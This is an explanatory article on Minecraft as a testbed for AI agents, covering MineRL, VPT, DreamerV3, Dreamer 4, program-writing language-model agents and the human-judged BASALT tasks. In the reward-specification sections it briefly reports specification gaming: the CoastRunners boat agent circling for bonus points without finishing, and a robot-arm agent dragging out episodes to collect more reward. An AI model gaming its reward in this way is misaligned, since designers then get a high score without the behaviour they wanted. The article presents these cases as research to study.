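# Minecraft as a test of wide generalisation and of learning from human preferences

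## What Minecraft is and how agents are trained in it

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore a three-dimensional world made of blocks, which they can break and place elsewhere. The Swedish company Mojang Studios released the finished game in 2011, and it has sold more than 425 million copies, more than any other video game. Artificial intelligence researchers use it to train and test agents, which are programs that observe the game and choose actions in it. Minecraft interests these researchers partly because its players do so many different things, which makes it well suited to testing whether an agent can take up an activity that its training did not include. It also has no score that settles who plays better, so an agent may have to learn from people's judgements what counts as playing well. Researchers disagree about what a Minecraft test should measure. Some favour fixed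 achievements, such as mining a diamond. Others favour tasks that people judge, a wide range of tasks, or new activities that people enjoy.

### The game

The game generates each world's plains, forests, oceans, mountains and caves from a number called a seed. Worlds with different seeds follow the same rules but have different maps.

In Survival mode the player begins with nothing. Hitting a tree yields wood, which the player can craft into a table and simple tools, where crafting means combining items into new ones. A wooden pickaxe breaks stone, a stone pickaxe breaks iron ore, and an iron pickaxe breaks diamond ore. In *MineRL*, Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) counted 371 items linked by such prerequisites and estimated that one player would need several hundred hours to work through them. The player also has to eat, and monsters appear in the dark, so newcomers soon learn to build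 a shelter before night. A player who dies drops everything and reappears at a starting point.

Creative mode removes these pressures. The player has nearly every block in unlimited supply, can fly, and usually takes no damage. A house is mostly there to look at, since the player doesn't need it to keep monsters out as they would in Survival.

Many people play together on servers, some of which have their own rules and customs. Players have also invented games within Minecraft, such as parkour races and build battles, in which contestants compete to construct something creative. In Skyblock, a world that one player published in 2011, players start with only a small floating island that has one tree and a chest. Programmers extend the game further with mods, which are changes to its code.

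Guss and colleagues write that Minecraft has "no single definable objective" and that players develop their own goals. The game does have something like an ending, an optional fight with a boss called the Ender Dragon, which players reach by finding and opening the right portal. The credits roll after the dragon's defeat, and the player then returns to the same world and can carry on indefinitely.

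### Why chess is easier to score

In chess, the better player is whoever wins more often against the same opponents, and a short program can check for checkmate. Katja Hofmann, who led one of the first Minecraft research projects, said in an interview with Microsoft Research (2018) that winning or losing gives a chess program a natural measure of success, and that the score is a similar measure in Atari games. She said many other tasks have no obvious measure, such as when an agent helps a person with whatever the person is trying to do.

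Minecraft is full of such tasks. If one player kills the dragon in an evening and another spends a month building a cathedral, neither has beaten the other. A race to kill the dragon would have a winner, but it would only show who is better at that race. To say that one agent is better at Minecraft than another, we have to specify which activities count, who or what judges each of them, and how to weigh building a good cathedral against killing the dragon.

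### How an agent learns to build a house

*The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest with human judges in which an agent has to build a house in a village. The new house must match the style of its neighbours, and the agent must not damage the village.

The agent's *observation* is the information it receives at one moment, usually the image on a player's screen. Its *action* is what it does next, such as pressing a key or moving the mouse. The game advances 20 steps a second, and the agent can take a new action at each step. *DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023) defines a *policy* as a mapping from observations to actions, written π(*a* | *o*), the probability that the agent selects action *a* when it receives observation *o*. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside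 it. The observation shows only part of the world, so an agent facing the front wall of its house cannot see a hole in the back.

*Reinforcement learning* trains the agent by trial and error. The designer writes a *reward function*, a rule that scores what happens to the agent, and training searches for the policy with the largest expected total reward. In a small example from Microsoft's *Malmo Platform Tutorial*, an agent has to cross a grid of blocks without falling into lava. It gains 100 points for reaching a blue block, loses 100 for touching the lava, and loses 1 for every step. A crossing in 20 steps scores 80, and a fall on the third step scores −103. At first the agent wanders and often dies. After each step it updates its estimate of how good that move was from that square. It then takes the move with the best estimate 99% of the time and a random one otherwise, so that it can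 find a better route if one exists.

Nobody has a similarly short rule for scoring how good a house is. A point for every new block would reward a long wall as much as a cottage with as many blocks, and a point for every enclosed room would reward a row of dirt boxes.

*Imitation learning* does not need the rule. People record themselves building houses, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces their actions. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, the network learns to predict from each recorded image what the person did next. The agent can learn the common parts of a task but miss an essential one. Shah and colleagues cloned the behaviour of people making waterfalls. Their agent went near waterfalls but usually did not create one, presumably because pouring out the water is a tiny fraction of the recorded actions. Novoseller and colleagues describe another weakness, which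 they call distribution drift. If a cloned agent puts a wall in the wrong place, it faces a scene that no recorded builder faced, so it has no example to copy.

People can also judge attempts instead of making them. A person watches videos of two agents at work on their houses and says which did better, and the answer is a *pairwise comparison*. A *reward model* is a network that learns to predict people's judgements, in this case their comparisons. It gives a number to each moment of an attempt, and the sum of these numbers is the attempt's total, *R*. Novoseller and colleagues convert two totals into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula:

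$$P(\text{attempt 1 preferred to attempt 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

The probability is one half when the totals are equal and about 0.88 when the first is higher by 2. Training adjusts the network to make the answers in the data as probable as possible under the formula. The finished reward model then replaces the reward function, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before.

The method takes a lot of human time because each comparison yields one bit of information, and early in training both attempts are often bad. In a tree-chopping task, Novoseller and colleagues avoided asking people for comparisons by assuming that any human recording was better than any attempt by the agent. Shah and colleagues call this whole family of methods *learning from human feedback*. They count any information about what the designer wants as feedback, including recordings and comparisons.

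### New maps, new tasks and new kinds of activity

Generalisation means doing well outside the training conditions. For example, an agent that builds a good house in the village where it trained might do badly in a neighbouring village. Some kinds of generalisation are much harder than others.

The mildest case is a new map. The agent still has to build a village house, but the world has a different seed, so the village may stand on a slope or the neighbours' houses may have another style. The BASALT contest tests this with worlds that come from the same generator as the training worlds but have different seeds. Some experiments don't change the map at all. Novoseller and colleagues, for example, used one seed throughout, so their tree-chopping agent always started in identical surroundings.

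A new task can also combine skills the agent already has. An agent that can build walls, hang a door and lure animals with food has most of the skills it needs to build a stable, even if it has never built one. The recordings that Guss and colleagues collected show how much Minecraft tasks overlap. Players who wanted a diamond gathered wood, torches and iron ore along the way. Players who wanted an iron pickaxe needed all of these too, while those who wanted cooked meat needed only some. If an agent trained to obtain an iron pickaxe then found a diamond, much of its success would come from skills it had already learned.

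*Wide generalisation* means doing well at activities that differ in kind from those in training. Such activities require more than recombination. In a parkour race, an agent trained to build houses has to jump across the blocks it used for walls. In Skyblock, it has no forest to return to when it runs out of wood. A build battle still involves building, but copying the neighbours' style, which was the goal of the village task, may now count against the agent. Whether an activity differs in kind is a matter of degree, since every activity in Minecraft uses the same key presses. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether a build battle is a new kind of activity or an old one with a new instruction.

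### Research platforms and their controls

*The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation* (Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues, 2016) presented Project Malmo, open-source software from Microsoft that connects agents to Minecraft for experiments ranging from navigation to collaboration. A researcher writes a mission file that specifies the world, the agent's starting position, the rewards and the available controls. The agent sends commands such as "move 1", which moves it forward at full speed. It can receive video or a list of the names of the blocks around it. Microsoft concedes in its tutorial that using the list "arguably constitutes cheating", because the goal is an agent that decides purely from what it sees.

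MineRL, which Guss and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2019, uses Malmo and adds the recordings that imitation learning needs. Players on a public server agreed to let the researchers record them. The first release contained more than 500 hours of play, or over 60 million pairs of a game state and the action a player took in it. Players who chose a set task earned in-game money in proportion to their reward, which in the tree-chopping task was one point per unit of wood. The researchers knew of no reward function for ordinary Survival play, so they paid those players only for time spent, to avoid imposing an artificial one.

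Before version 1.0, MineRL agents could craft an item with a single command and received a list of their inventory by default. Version 1.0 removed both, so an agent now has to use the crafting menus with the mouse, as a person does. In most MineRL environments the agent sees only a colour image of 640 by 360 pixels, according to MineRL's *General Information*. Keyboard and mouse control makes simple tasks hard, because an agent has many actions to choose from. One common scheme has 8,641 button combinations and 121 camera movements. Novoseller and colleagues judged that too many to learn from their data, which included 25 recordings of tree chopping, so they switched off the actions that the task did not need.

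The alternative is to let the agent write programs. Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library, lets a program make a character walk to a point, dig, craft or attack, and read the character's health and surroundings. The agents that use it are often large language models, systems that generate text and code, and they need no special training in Minecraft. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of a Google coding agent the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, which is what "beats" refers to in the title. The agents succeeded on Easy difficulty after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, in which an agent using the keyboard could take about 670 actions. The agents could also read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behaviour phase, which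 human players can't see on screen.

Program interfaces differ in how much they do for the agent. An earlier system, Voyager, had ready-made commands for mining a block or crafting an item. The agents in *OpenKAGE* (2026) have only basic actions and must compose the rest themselves, although their world does not change between programs. *VistaWise* (2025) objects more generally to program control because many environments have no programming interface, so an agent that depends on one cannot use its skills there. Keyboard and mouse work in almost any computer game. However, a researcher studying planning or teamwork may not care whether the agent can use a mouse.

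Some recent tests mix the two. *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents screenshots and lets them use movement commands as well as the keyboard and mouse to find their way around Minecraft copies of 30 real places. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the 180 tasks. *Mine Odyssey* disabled automatic route-finding, which would have made the tasks much easier, whereas the agents that defeated the dragon had a route-finding plugin. Differences like this make it harder to claim that one agent is better than another. If two agents built identical village houses, one by guiding a mouse for an hour and the other by sending a list of coordinates, a judge who saw only the houses could not tell which agent had used which method.

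## The case for measuring fixed achievements

The simplest way to compare two Minecraft agents is to pick a goal and count how often each agent achieves it. Researchers have most often chosen obtaining a diamond. A few lines of code can check whether an agent has one in its inventory. The result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, so one laboratory can repeat another's test years later and compare the numbers.

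The check also takes almost no human time. In 2025, one research team gave an agent 1,000 attempts, each from a fresh start and up to an hour long. A person would need up to 1,000 hours to watch them all. Automatic checking matters most when success is rare. If an agent finds a diamond once in 150 attempts, a judge who watched ten of them would probably see it fail every time, but counting diamonds over 1,000 attempts can distinguish it from an agent that never finds any.

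A test is of little use if an agent can pass it by luck. Diamonds lie deep underground, and a player has to make a series of tools before mining one. The whole process takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. In Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* (2025), Danijar Hafner of Google DeepMind said researchers settled on diamonds because of this long chain of steps. He added that every game uses a newly generated world, so an agent cannot memorise a route.

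### From wood to diamond

In *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, Guss, Codel and Hofmann (2019) turned the search into a standard task called ObtainDiamond. The agent starts at a random place in a random world and has to collect twelve items, most of which it needs to get the next one. The rewards below come from the 2021 contest, described by Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*.

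| Item | How a player gets it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Hit a tree | 1 |
| Planks | Craft from logs | 2 |
| Stick | Craft from planks | 4 |
| Crafting table | Craft from planks | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Craft from planks and sticks at the table | 8 |
| Stone | Mine with the wooden pickaxe | 16 |
| Furnace | Craft from stone at the table | 32 |
| Stone pickaxe | Craft from stone and sticks at the table | 32 |
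| Iron ore | Mine with the stone pickaxe | 64 |
| Iron ingot | Heat the ore in the furnace | 128 |
| Iron pickaxe | Craft from ingots and sticks at the table | 256 |
| Diamond | Mine with the iron pickaxe | 1,024 |

Reinforcement learning needs some success to learn from, so the agent is also rewarded for intermediate steps. If only the diamond counted, almost every early attempt would score zero, and the agent couldn't learn which actions work better. Even a log is hard to get by chance. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) point out in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that an agent using a person's controls has to attack a tree for 60 consecutive steps to gather one log. If it attacks with probability 1/2 at each step, its chance of doing so is (1/2)^60, less than one in a billion billion.

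Each reward counts once per episode, so an agent cannot get a high score by repeatedly chopping trees. The rewards also grow steeply along the chain. An agent that collects everything except the diamond scores 547, and the diamond brings the total to 1,571. Kanervisto and colleagues wanted to rank an agent that sometimes gets close to a diamond above one that reliably collects wood.

### The MineRL Diamond competition

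The contest ran three times, from 2019 to 2021, at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Getting systems to obtain diamonds was not its organisers' only aim. Guss and colleagues explained in their proposal that the best reinforcement learning systems needed ever more practice, so fewer researchers could afford to work on them. The contest therefore limited both practice and computation.

In 2021, an agent in the main track could take at most 8 million actions in the game during training, which is about 111 hours of play. Training had to finish within four days on a single NVIDIA K80 graphics processor. Entrants could also use MineRL's recordings of human players. The finalists submitted their training code, and the organisers ran it from scratch on their own server, with seeds the entrants had not seen.

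The rules also banned hand-written behaviour and additional rewards. To make the ban harder to evade, the organisers scrambled the observations and actions into numbers that people couldn't interpret, so entrants could no longer write rules such as "if there is wood in the inventory, craft planks".

Nobody found a diamond under these limits in any of the three years. The winner of the main track in 2021 averaged 76.97 points, less than the 99 available for everything up to the stone pickaxe. Kanervisto and colleagues noticed that many agents got stuck at the wooden pickaxe. To make one, an agent has to craft a table, place it, look at it and choose the right command. It needs to do this only once per episode, and the practice limit allowed about 450 full-length episodes, so it had few chances to learn the step.

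In 2021 the organisers added an open track that allowed any method, and agents in that track did find diamonds. The winning team, WinOrGoHome, designed a set of 20 useful actions and a more detailed reward. Its agent trained on about 2.5 billion frames, roughly 300 times the main track's limit, and found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. The runner-up, X3, wrote nearly all of its agent's behaviour by hand and used learning only to chop trees. Its agent found a diamond in 10% of runs.

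Kanervisto and colleagues explain X3's success by noting that a single if-then statement can handle crafting, whereas finding a tree and walking up to it is hard to program. The result also exposes a weakness in the argument for fixed achievements. Whether an agent obtained a diamond is unambiguous, but hand-written rules and learned behaviour earn the same score. To measure learning, the organisers had to inspect code, disqualify teams and retrain every finalist, which made the test considerably more work to run.

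### Video PreTraining

In 2022, OpenAI obtained diamonds with ordinary keyboard and mouse controls by using far more data and computation than the competition allowed. Behavioural cloning cannot directly use the huge amount of Minecraft video on the internet, because a video shows what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed. Video PreTraining, or VPT, fills in the missing key presses.

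Baker and colleagues first paid contractors to play while software recorded their screens, keys and mouse movements. They trained an *inverse dynamics model* on 1,962 hours of these recordings to infer which action a player took from the frames before and after it. If the inventory screen appears in the next frame, for example, the player almost certainly just pressed the key that opens it. Inferring a past action is much easier than predicting the next one, because the model does not have to guess what the player intends. The model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly on recordings it had not been trained on. In later tests with a smaller set of videos, 100 hours of contractor play worked about as well as the full amount.

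The team then found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video on the web. They removed segments that had overlays, such as a player's face, or that came from Creative mode or other versions of the game, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled every frame with an action. Training a network with half a billion parameters to imitate the labelled play took about nine days on 720 graphics processors.

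The resulting agent could chop trees, swim, hunt animals and eat what it found, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour on average, while the contractors made 5.44.

Training the model further to imitate more specific kinds of play helped. The team trained one copy on videos of players starting a new world and another on videos of contractors building a simple house within ten minutes. The house-building copy made 213 times as many crafting tables as the original and was the first to make stone tools. However, the copy trained on new worlds was the better starting point for reinforcement learning.

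In the last stage, this agent played about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes. It received a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, one step beyond the diamond. While still learning to collect logs, it might have forgotten skills that would earn rewards only later, such as whatever it had learned from the videos about using a furnace. The team therefore added a penalty that grew as the agent's choices moved away from those of the imitating network. Without the penalty, the agent never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

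The finished agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, found a diamond in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. For human players with the same goal and time limit, the figures were 57%, 15% and 12%. These results fit Baker and colleagues' description of the agent as human-level at making iron pickaxes and mining diamonds. But people made a diamond pickaxe in four out of five episodes in which they found a diamond, compared with roughly one out of eight for the agent.

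An agent that started reinforcement learning without first imitating human play never learned to collect logs reliably. In 2022, this was strong evidence that an agent using the same controls as a person needed human examples to get started on the chain. OpenAI released the trained network, and later competition entries used it as a starting point.

### Learning inside a model of the game

DreamerV3 obtained diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues designed it as a general method for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and robot control, and applied it to Minecraft without adjusting its settings (*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, 2023). *Nature* published a version in April 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

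The method depends on a *world model*, a network that learns to predict how the game will respond to the agent's actions. The model compresses each observation into a short code. Given the current code and an action, it predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode will end. The agent practises using these predictions. It starts from a moment it has experienced in the real game, chooses an action, receives the predicted result and continues for 15 steps. Minecraft does not have to run during this practice, so the agent can practise a lot with only a little real play. Meanwhile, the agent keeps playing the real game, and the new experience improves the model.

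Fifteen steps are less than a second of play. To take account of what happens later, another network, called the critic, estimates the rewards still to come. The agent tries to maximise a total in which later rewards count for less:

$$R_t = r_t + 0.997\,r_{t+1} + 0.997^2\,r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here *r* is the reward at each step. A reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) ahead counts for about 5% of its full value. A diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing, so an agent at its first tree has almost no incentive to aim for one and needs rewards for the milestones in between. DreamerV3 received one point for each of the twelve items, and it gained or lost a hundredth of a point for each heart of health gained or lost.

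Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents, each for about nine days on one graphics processor. All ten found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or roughly 1,400 hours of play. None of the agents they trained with three other reinforcement learning methods found one.

Ten agents found diamonds, but at the end of training they did so in only 0.4% of episodes. Each agent played at least 2,700 episodes, so it could find a diamond once and still fail nearly every time. Both figures are accurate, but the first sounds more impressive, so anyone comparing agents has to check which kind a paper reports.

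The team also made the game easier to control. They used an early version of MineRL, which had single-command crafting and an inventory list. They used an altered setting for breaking blocks, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random struggles to keep a key pressed. The software held the jump key down for 200 milliseconds so that a jump took only one command. Episodes lasted up to 30 minutes and no longer ended when the agent broke diamond ore, because that rule had sometimes ended them before it could pick up the diamond. DreamerV3 therefore showed that an agent can discover the whole chain without human data when the controls are simpler and each item brings a reward, but it did not show this for VPT's task.

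Dreamer 4 returned to playing with the keyboard, mouse and screen that a person uses. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set themselves a different restriction by not letting the agent play Minecraft until its final test. They had robots in mind, for which trial and error can be slow or dangerous. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of the contractor recordings that OpenAI had released with VPT.

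Training had three stages. A world model learned to predict the recorded video from the recorded actions. The agent then learned to imitate players on 20 small tasks, such as mining iron ore or placing a furnace, and to predict when each task was complete. Finally it practised the tasks by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

In testing, Dreamer 4 played 1,000 episodes of up to an hour each in random worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. Before the last stage of training, which was practice inside the model, it had made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes and found no diamonds. The practice evidently improved on imitation, although seven diamonds are too few to give a precise success rate for finding them.

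The agent also had help with planning. During the test it followed a fixed sequence of 25 instructions, starting with ten logs and twenty planks and ending with "mine diamond". The researchers had worked out the order of the steps, so the agent only had to carry them out. VPT and DreamerV3 had no such list.

Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less data than VPT, which learned from 70,000 hours of filtered video. This is a fairer comparison than Hafner and colleagues' figure of 100, which counts all 270,000 hours that OpenAI found before filtering.

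They also tested the world model by letting a person play inside it. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The model had a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason. In another experiment, the team gave the model only video, without the recorded key presses, from two of the game's three regions, the Nether and the End. It still predicted the effects of actions there fairly well, achieving 76% of the gain in image accuracy of a model given all the key presses. This is an interesting sign of generalisation in predicting video, but the team didn't test whether the agent could act in those regions.

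The four diamond rates look comparable until one sets them beside the conditions of each test.

| Agent | Episodes with a diamond | Time limit | Training data | Controls in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome (2021) | 21% | 15 minutes | 2.5 billion frames of its own play | 20 hand-designed actions |
| VPT (2022) | almost 20% | 10 minutes | 70,000 hours of web video, then about 194,000 hours of its own play | Keyboard and mouse |
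| DreamerV3 (2023) | 0.4% | 30 minutes | 1,400 hours of its own play | Simplified, with single-command crafting |
| Dreamer 4 (2025) | 0.7% | 60 minutes | 2,541 hours of recordings | Keyboard and mouse, with 25 instructions |

VPT found diamonds far more often than DreamerV3, but it also had nearly 140 times as much practice in the game and was first trained on videos of people playing. The table therefore can't show which method is better. That would require running both with the same controls, data and time limit.

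### Finding ore without looking for it

Language-model agents that write programs now find diamonds much more often, but it is less clear whether the agents do the searching. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a typical command, mineBlock, which an agent can use to request diamond ore. The command's code searches all the blocks that the game has loaded nearby, including those buried in solid rock, and walks the character to a match, so the agent gets a diamond without searching for one itself.

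Yi and colleagues built two versions of the same tools. One could use any block in the loaded area, as the standard tools do, while the other could use only blocks the character had seen or touched. Agents had an hour of game time to progress towards a portal to the End, with 22 scored milestones along the way, including a diamond. Each agent played five times in each of ten worlds.

Agents based on three mid-sized language models reached the diamond in 76% to 94% of runs with the standard tools and in 32% to 40% with the restricted ones. The strongest agent tested, based on Kimi K3.1 Pro, did so in 72% of runs with the restricted tools. A weaker model with access to hidden ore could therefore outscore a stronger one without it.

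Hiding the ore only from the language model did not fix this. When the researchers restricted everything the model could see or ask about but let its tools read hidden blocks, two of the models recovered 70% to 98% of the lost score. Even the restricted version gave the model advantages over a human player. The character could see in every direction at once and equally well in the dark, every visible block came with its correct name, and the game paused while the model was thinking.

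EviCraft's comparison partly supports measuring fixed achievements, because only a repeatable, automatic test could have isolated the effect of a single tool so clearly. But it also shows that obtaining a diamond is evidence of exploration only if the agent had to explore, so a published success rate needs a description of the information the agent and its tools could use.

### What agents can do besides mining diamonds

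Even with those conditions, the diamond results are an achievement. In its successful episodes, Dreamer 4 took nearly 21 minutes on average, or about 25,000 actions, to get a diamond, and a fatal mistake at any point would have ended the attempt. DreamerV3 learned every step of the chain by trial and error, with rewards for the steps but no demonstrations. Both worked in worlds they had never seen, so neither could have succeeded by memorising a map.

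The diamond score measures generalisation to new maps, but the task itself stayed the same from training to test, and all 20 of Dreamer 4's practice tasks were parts of it. VPT's imitation-trained agent also hunted animals and explored villages, but the diamond score did not measure whether it could still do so after 1.3 million episodes of mining practice. Two agents with the same diamond rate could differ completely in their ability to build a stable. VPT's agent could not take a request to build one, because it chose its actions from past observations alone and, outside some preliminary experiments, had no way to receive instructions.

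Supporters of fixed achievements can reply that the diamond chain uses skills that most of Survival mode requires, such as gathering wood, making tools and staying alive. This is plausible, and MineRL's recordings show that tasks on the chain overlap, but researchers would have to test activities outside the chain to confirm it.

Another reply is to choose harder achievements. Jeff Clune, one of VPT's developers, told Scientific American in 2025 that killing the Ender Dragon was an even bigger target, and a team of Gemini agents killed it the following year. Yi and colleagues' 22 milestones extend the sequence of achievements in the same direction. A longer sequence requires more planning and persistence, and a program can still check every achievement. However, it does not help with judging the village house, because a program that checks the inventory for planks and doors cannot tell whether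 the house matches its neighbours.

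## The case for tasks that only people can judge

The village house is one of four tasks in BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. Shah and colleagues proposed the contest in 2021 and ran it alongside that year's Diamond competition. They supplied no reward function and left the scoring to human judges.

### Reward as evidence

Reinforcement learning treats a reward function as defining good behaviour in every possible situation. Rohin Shah, the contest's lead organiser, objected in an interview on the podcast TalkRL that no designer has thought of every situation and checked that the function rewards the right behaviour in each. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent learned to circle endlessly, collecting power-ups that earned bonus points. Its score kept rising, but it never finished the race.

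Shah and colleagues want to treat a reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, and to collect other evidence too. For example, a rule of one point per block is decent evidence that the designer wants a building. If people prefer a cottage to a long wall, that preference is also evidence, and it suggests that the rule is incomplete. A method that treated the rule as the definition of a good house would have to ignore that preference.

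Another advantage of recordings, comparisons and corrections, according to Shah, is that they concern particular situations that a person can look at, so nobody has to foresee every case. The agent still has to work out what people would want in situations they never saw, and it can get that wrong. Learning from people therefore replaces the problem of writing a general rule with that of generalising from examples, and researchers need a way to test how well a method generalises.

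### Scores that agents can earn without feedback

The usual test was to take an environment with a known score, hide the score from the agent and train it on human feedback. Researchers took a high final score as a sign that the agent had learned what people wanted. Shah and colleagues object that the environment itself can reveal the goal.

An agent can learn to play some Atari games without being rewarded for playing well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games without using the score or telling the agents when a game had ended. At each step the agent predicted what would happen next, and its reward was the size of its error, so training pushed it towards situations it could not yet predict. This was enough for it to learn to play Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. The pattern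 of bricks became harder to predict as more of them disappeared, while losing brought back the full wall, which the agent had seen many times. Keeping the ball in play therefore produced larger errors and also happened to score points.

Curious agents had mixed results in Atari games, although Shah and colleagues conclude that they tend to score highly. The better version beat an agent that acted at random, which is a low bar, in 75% of the games. In some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random. Still, a good score in Breakout is poor evidence that an agent learned from people, since it could have scored well without them.

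The other example is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling over. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied an imitation method in which a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability *D* that a move came from an expert and not from the agent. The agent then receives the reward

$$r = -\log(1 - D)$$

so it earns more for moves that look like the expert's. In one experiment the team left the discriminator untrained, so that *D* was 0.5 for every move and the reward was always log 2, or about 0.69. The agent had no demonstrations to learn from. But it earned the same amount for every step until it fell, so it learned to stay up. Hopper's own score also includes a bonus for staying up, and the agent reached about 1,000 points, a third of what an expert gets. That was more than behavioural cloning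 achieved with demonstrations, although the team had kept only one in every 20 steps of those demonstrations to make imitation harder.

Researchers could guard against this without abandoning such environments by training a control agent on a constant reward and crediting a method only with its improvement over that agent. The problem also depends on the task. Kostrikov and colleagues found that the same formula failed completely when a robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, even with a trained discriminator and 600 human demonstrations. The formula never gives a negative reward, so the agent could collect more reward by taking longer.

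A control agent would not solve another problem that Shah raises in his *Alignment Newsletter*. Researchers often choose a method's settings by checking which ones raise the hidden score. Someone with a real task has no hidden score to check, so published results may be better than anyone could achieve in practice.

Shah says that a better test needs a task whose reward function is hard to write and an environment that allows many other goals. Minecraft easily meets the second requirement. In Pong a player either hits the ball back or loses the point, but a Minecraft player who stays alive may be farming, mining or standing in a field, so survival is almost no evidence that the agent has made a waterfall. BASALT needs human judges because of the first requirement, since a program that graded attempts reliably could itself serve as the reward function. *BEDD* (2023), which presents a dataset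 of demonstrations and evaluations for the BASALT tasks, argues that in most other benchmarks for learning from human feedback, the feedback is not critical for identifying the task.

### The four tasks

In FindCave, the agent starts on a plain and has to find a cave that the game generated; a hole it digs itself does not count. A person recognises a cave easily, but the agent receives only an image, in which the mouth of a cave may be a dark patch on a hillside. The agent ends its attempt by throwing a snowball, so it also has to decide when it has found a cave.

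In MakeWaterfall, the agent starts among steep hills with two buckets of water. It has to create a waterfall and then take a scenic photograph of it by throwing a snowball while facing the view. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the task description, which calls for a "beautiful" waterfall and a "nice" view of it. A program could record whether the agent emptied a bucket, but it has no obvious way to tell a beautiful waterfall from a dull one. Even detecting a waterfall in a rectangle of pixels is hard to program, and Shah told TalkRL that he would have no idea how to do it. The hills may also contain natural waterfalls, and AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, warned entrants that an agent without memory would struggle to tell whether a waterfall was its own.

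CreateVillageAnimalPen puts the agent in a village with building materials and several kinds of animal food. It has to build a pen next to one of the houses and lure in two chickens, cows, sheep or pigs, so that a player could breed them. A pen can be almost any shape, and a house wall or a steep bank might serve as one side. A judge also has to decide how to rate a secure pen that blocks the villagers' path.

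BuildVillageHouse was meant to be the hardest task. The agent carries materials for several types of village, so it has to work out which ones suit the houses around it. Style also includes the shape of the roof and the proportions of the walls, and judges may disagree about whether an exact copy of the house next door is ideal or lazy. The agent must also avoid damaging the village "in any way". A programmer could penalise breaking a wall or taking a door, but would probably miss some other kind of damage, such as flooding a field.

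Some of these difficulties are matters of taste, while others exist only because the agent cannot see the game's data. The game records every block, so a programmer with access to that record could largely check whether an agent is in a natural cave or whether a fence encloses two cows. A reader of Shah's newsletter suggested that automatic checks could handle parts of the tasks. Shah replied that the organisers could have graded agents with internal data that entrants were not allowed to use, but had not thought of any such tasks they liked as much.

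Ryu and colleagues report success rates on FindCave and MakeWaterfall for an agent trained partly on videos of people doing these tasks. A success rate counts each attempt as either a success or a failure. This works for finding a cave, but it cannot show that one successful waterfall is more beautiful than another.

### Rules and judging

Entrants received the four descriptions, between 40 and 80 recordings of people doing each task, and a simple agent trained by behavioural cloning to improve on. They could use any training method. Unlike in the Diamond competition, they could hand-write behaviour, and they could also write a reward function if they thought one would work. Shah and colleagues reasoned that nobody restricts how people build AI systems in the real world. The open rules would also test their claim that the tasks required learning from people. The winners in both 2021 and 2022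 relied partly on hand-written code.

The main restriction was that entrants could not extract data from the simulator beyond what the organisers provided. AIcrowd gave the distance to a tree and a list of all surrounding blocks as examples of forbidden information. The restriction also applied during training, so an entrant could not use the game's data to reward an agent for being in a village, even if the finished agent saw only the screen. Shah and colleagues wanted methods that would work outside games, where there is usually no perfect simulator.

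Training for all four tasks together could take at most four days of computation and ten hours of live human feedback. According to the proposal, such limits were meant to keep retraining the leading agents affordable for the organisers, give small teams a chance, and encourage methods that use people's time efficiently. Contractors would supply the feedback during retraining, so they had to be able to use each entrant's software after at most half an hour of instruction.

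To compare two agents, a judge read the task description, looked at example attempts for calibration, and then watched both agents attempt the task in the same world. The judge chose the better attempt and answered questions about specific features of it. The organisers calculated a score for each agent from thousands of these choices. Website visitors and the entrants judged the first round, and paid contractors judged the final one, at an estimated cost of $100 per submission.

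### Repeatability and bias

Shah and colleagues call human evaluation an "unavoidable evil". They admit that rerunning the judging would not give exactly the same numbers, because different people make different choices. But they expected the results to be similar, and planned to reduce the noise by collecting enough comparisons.

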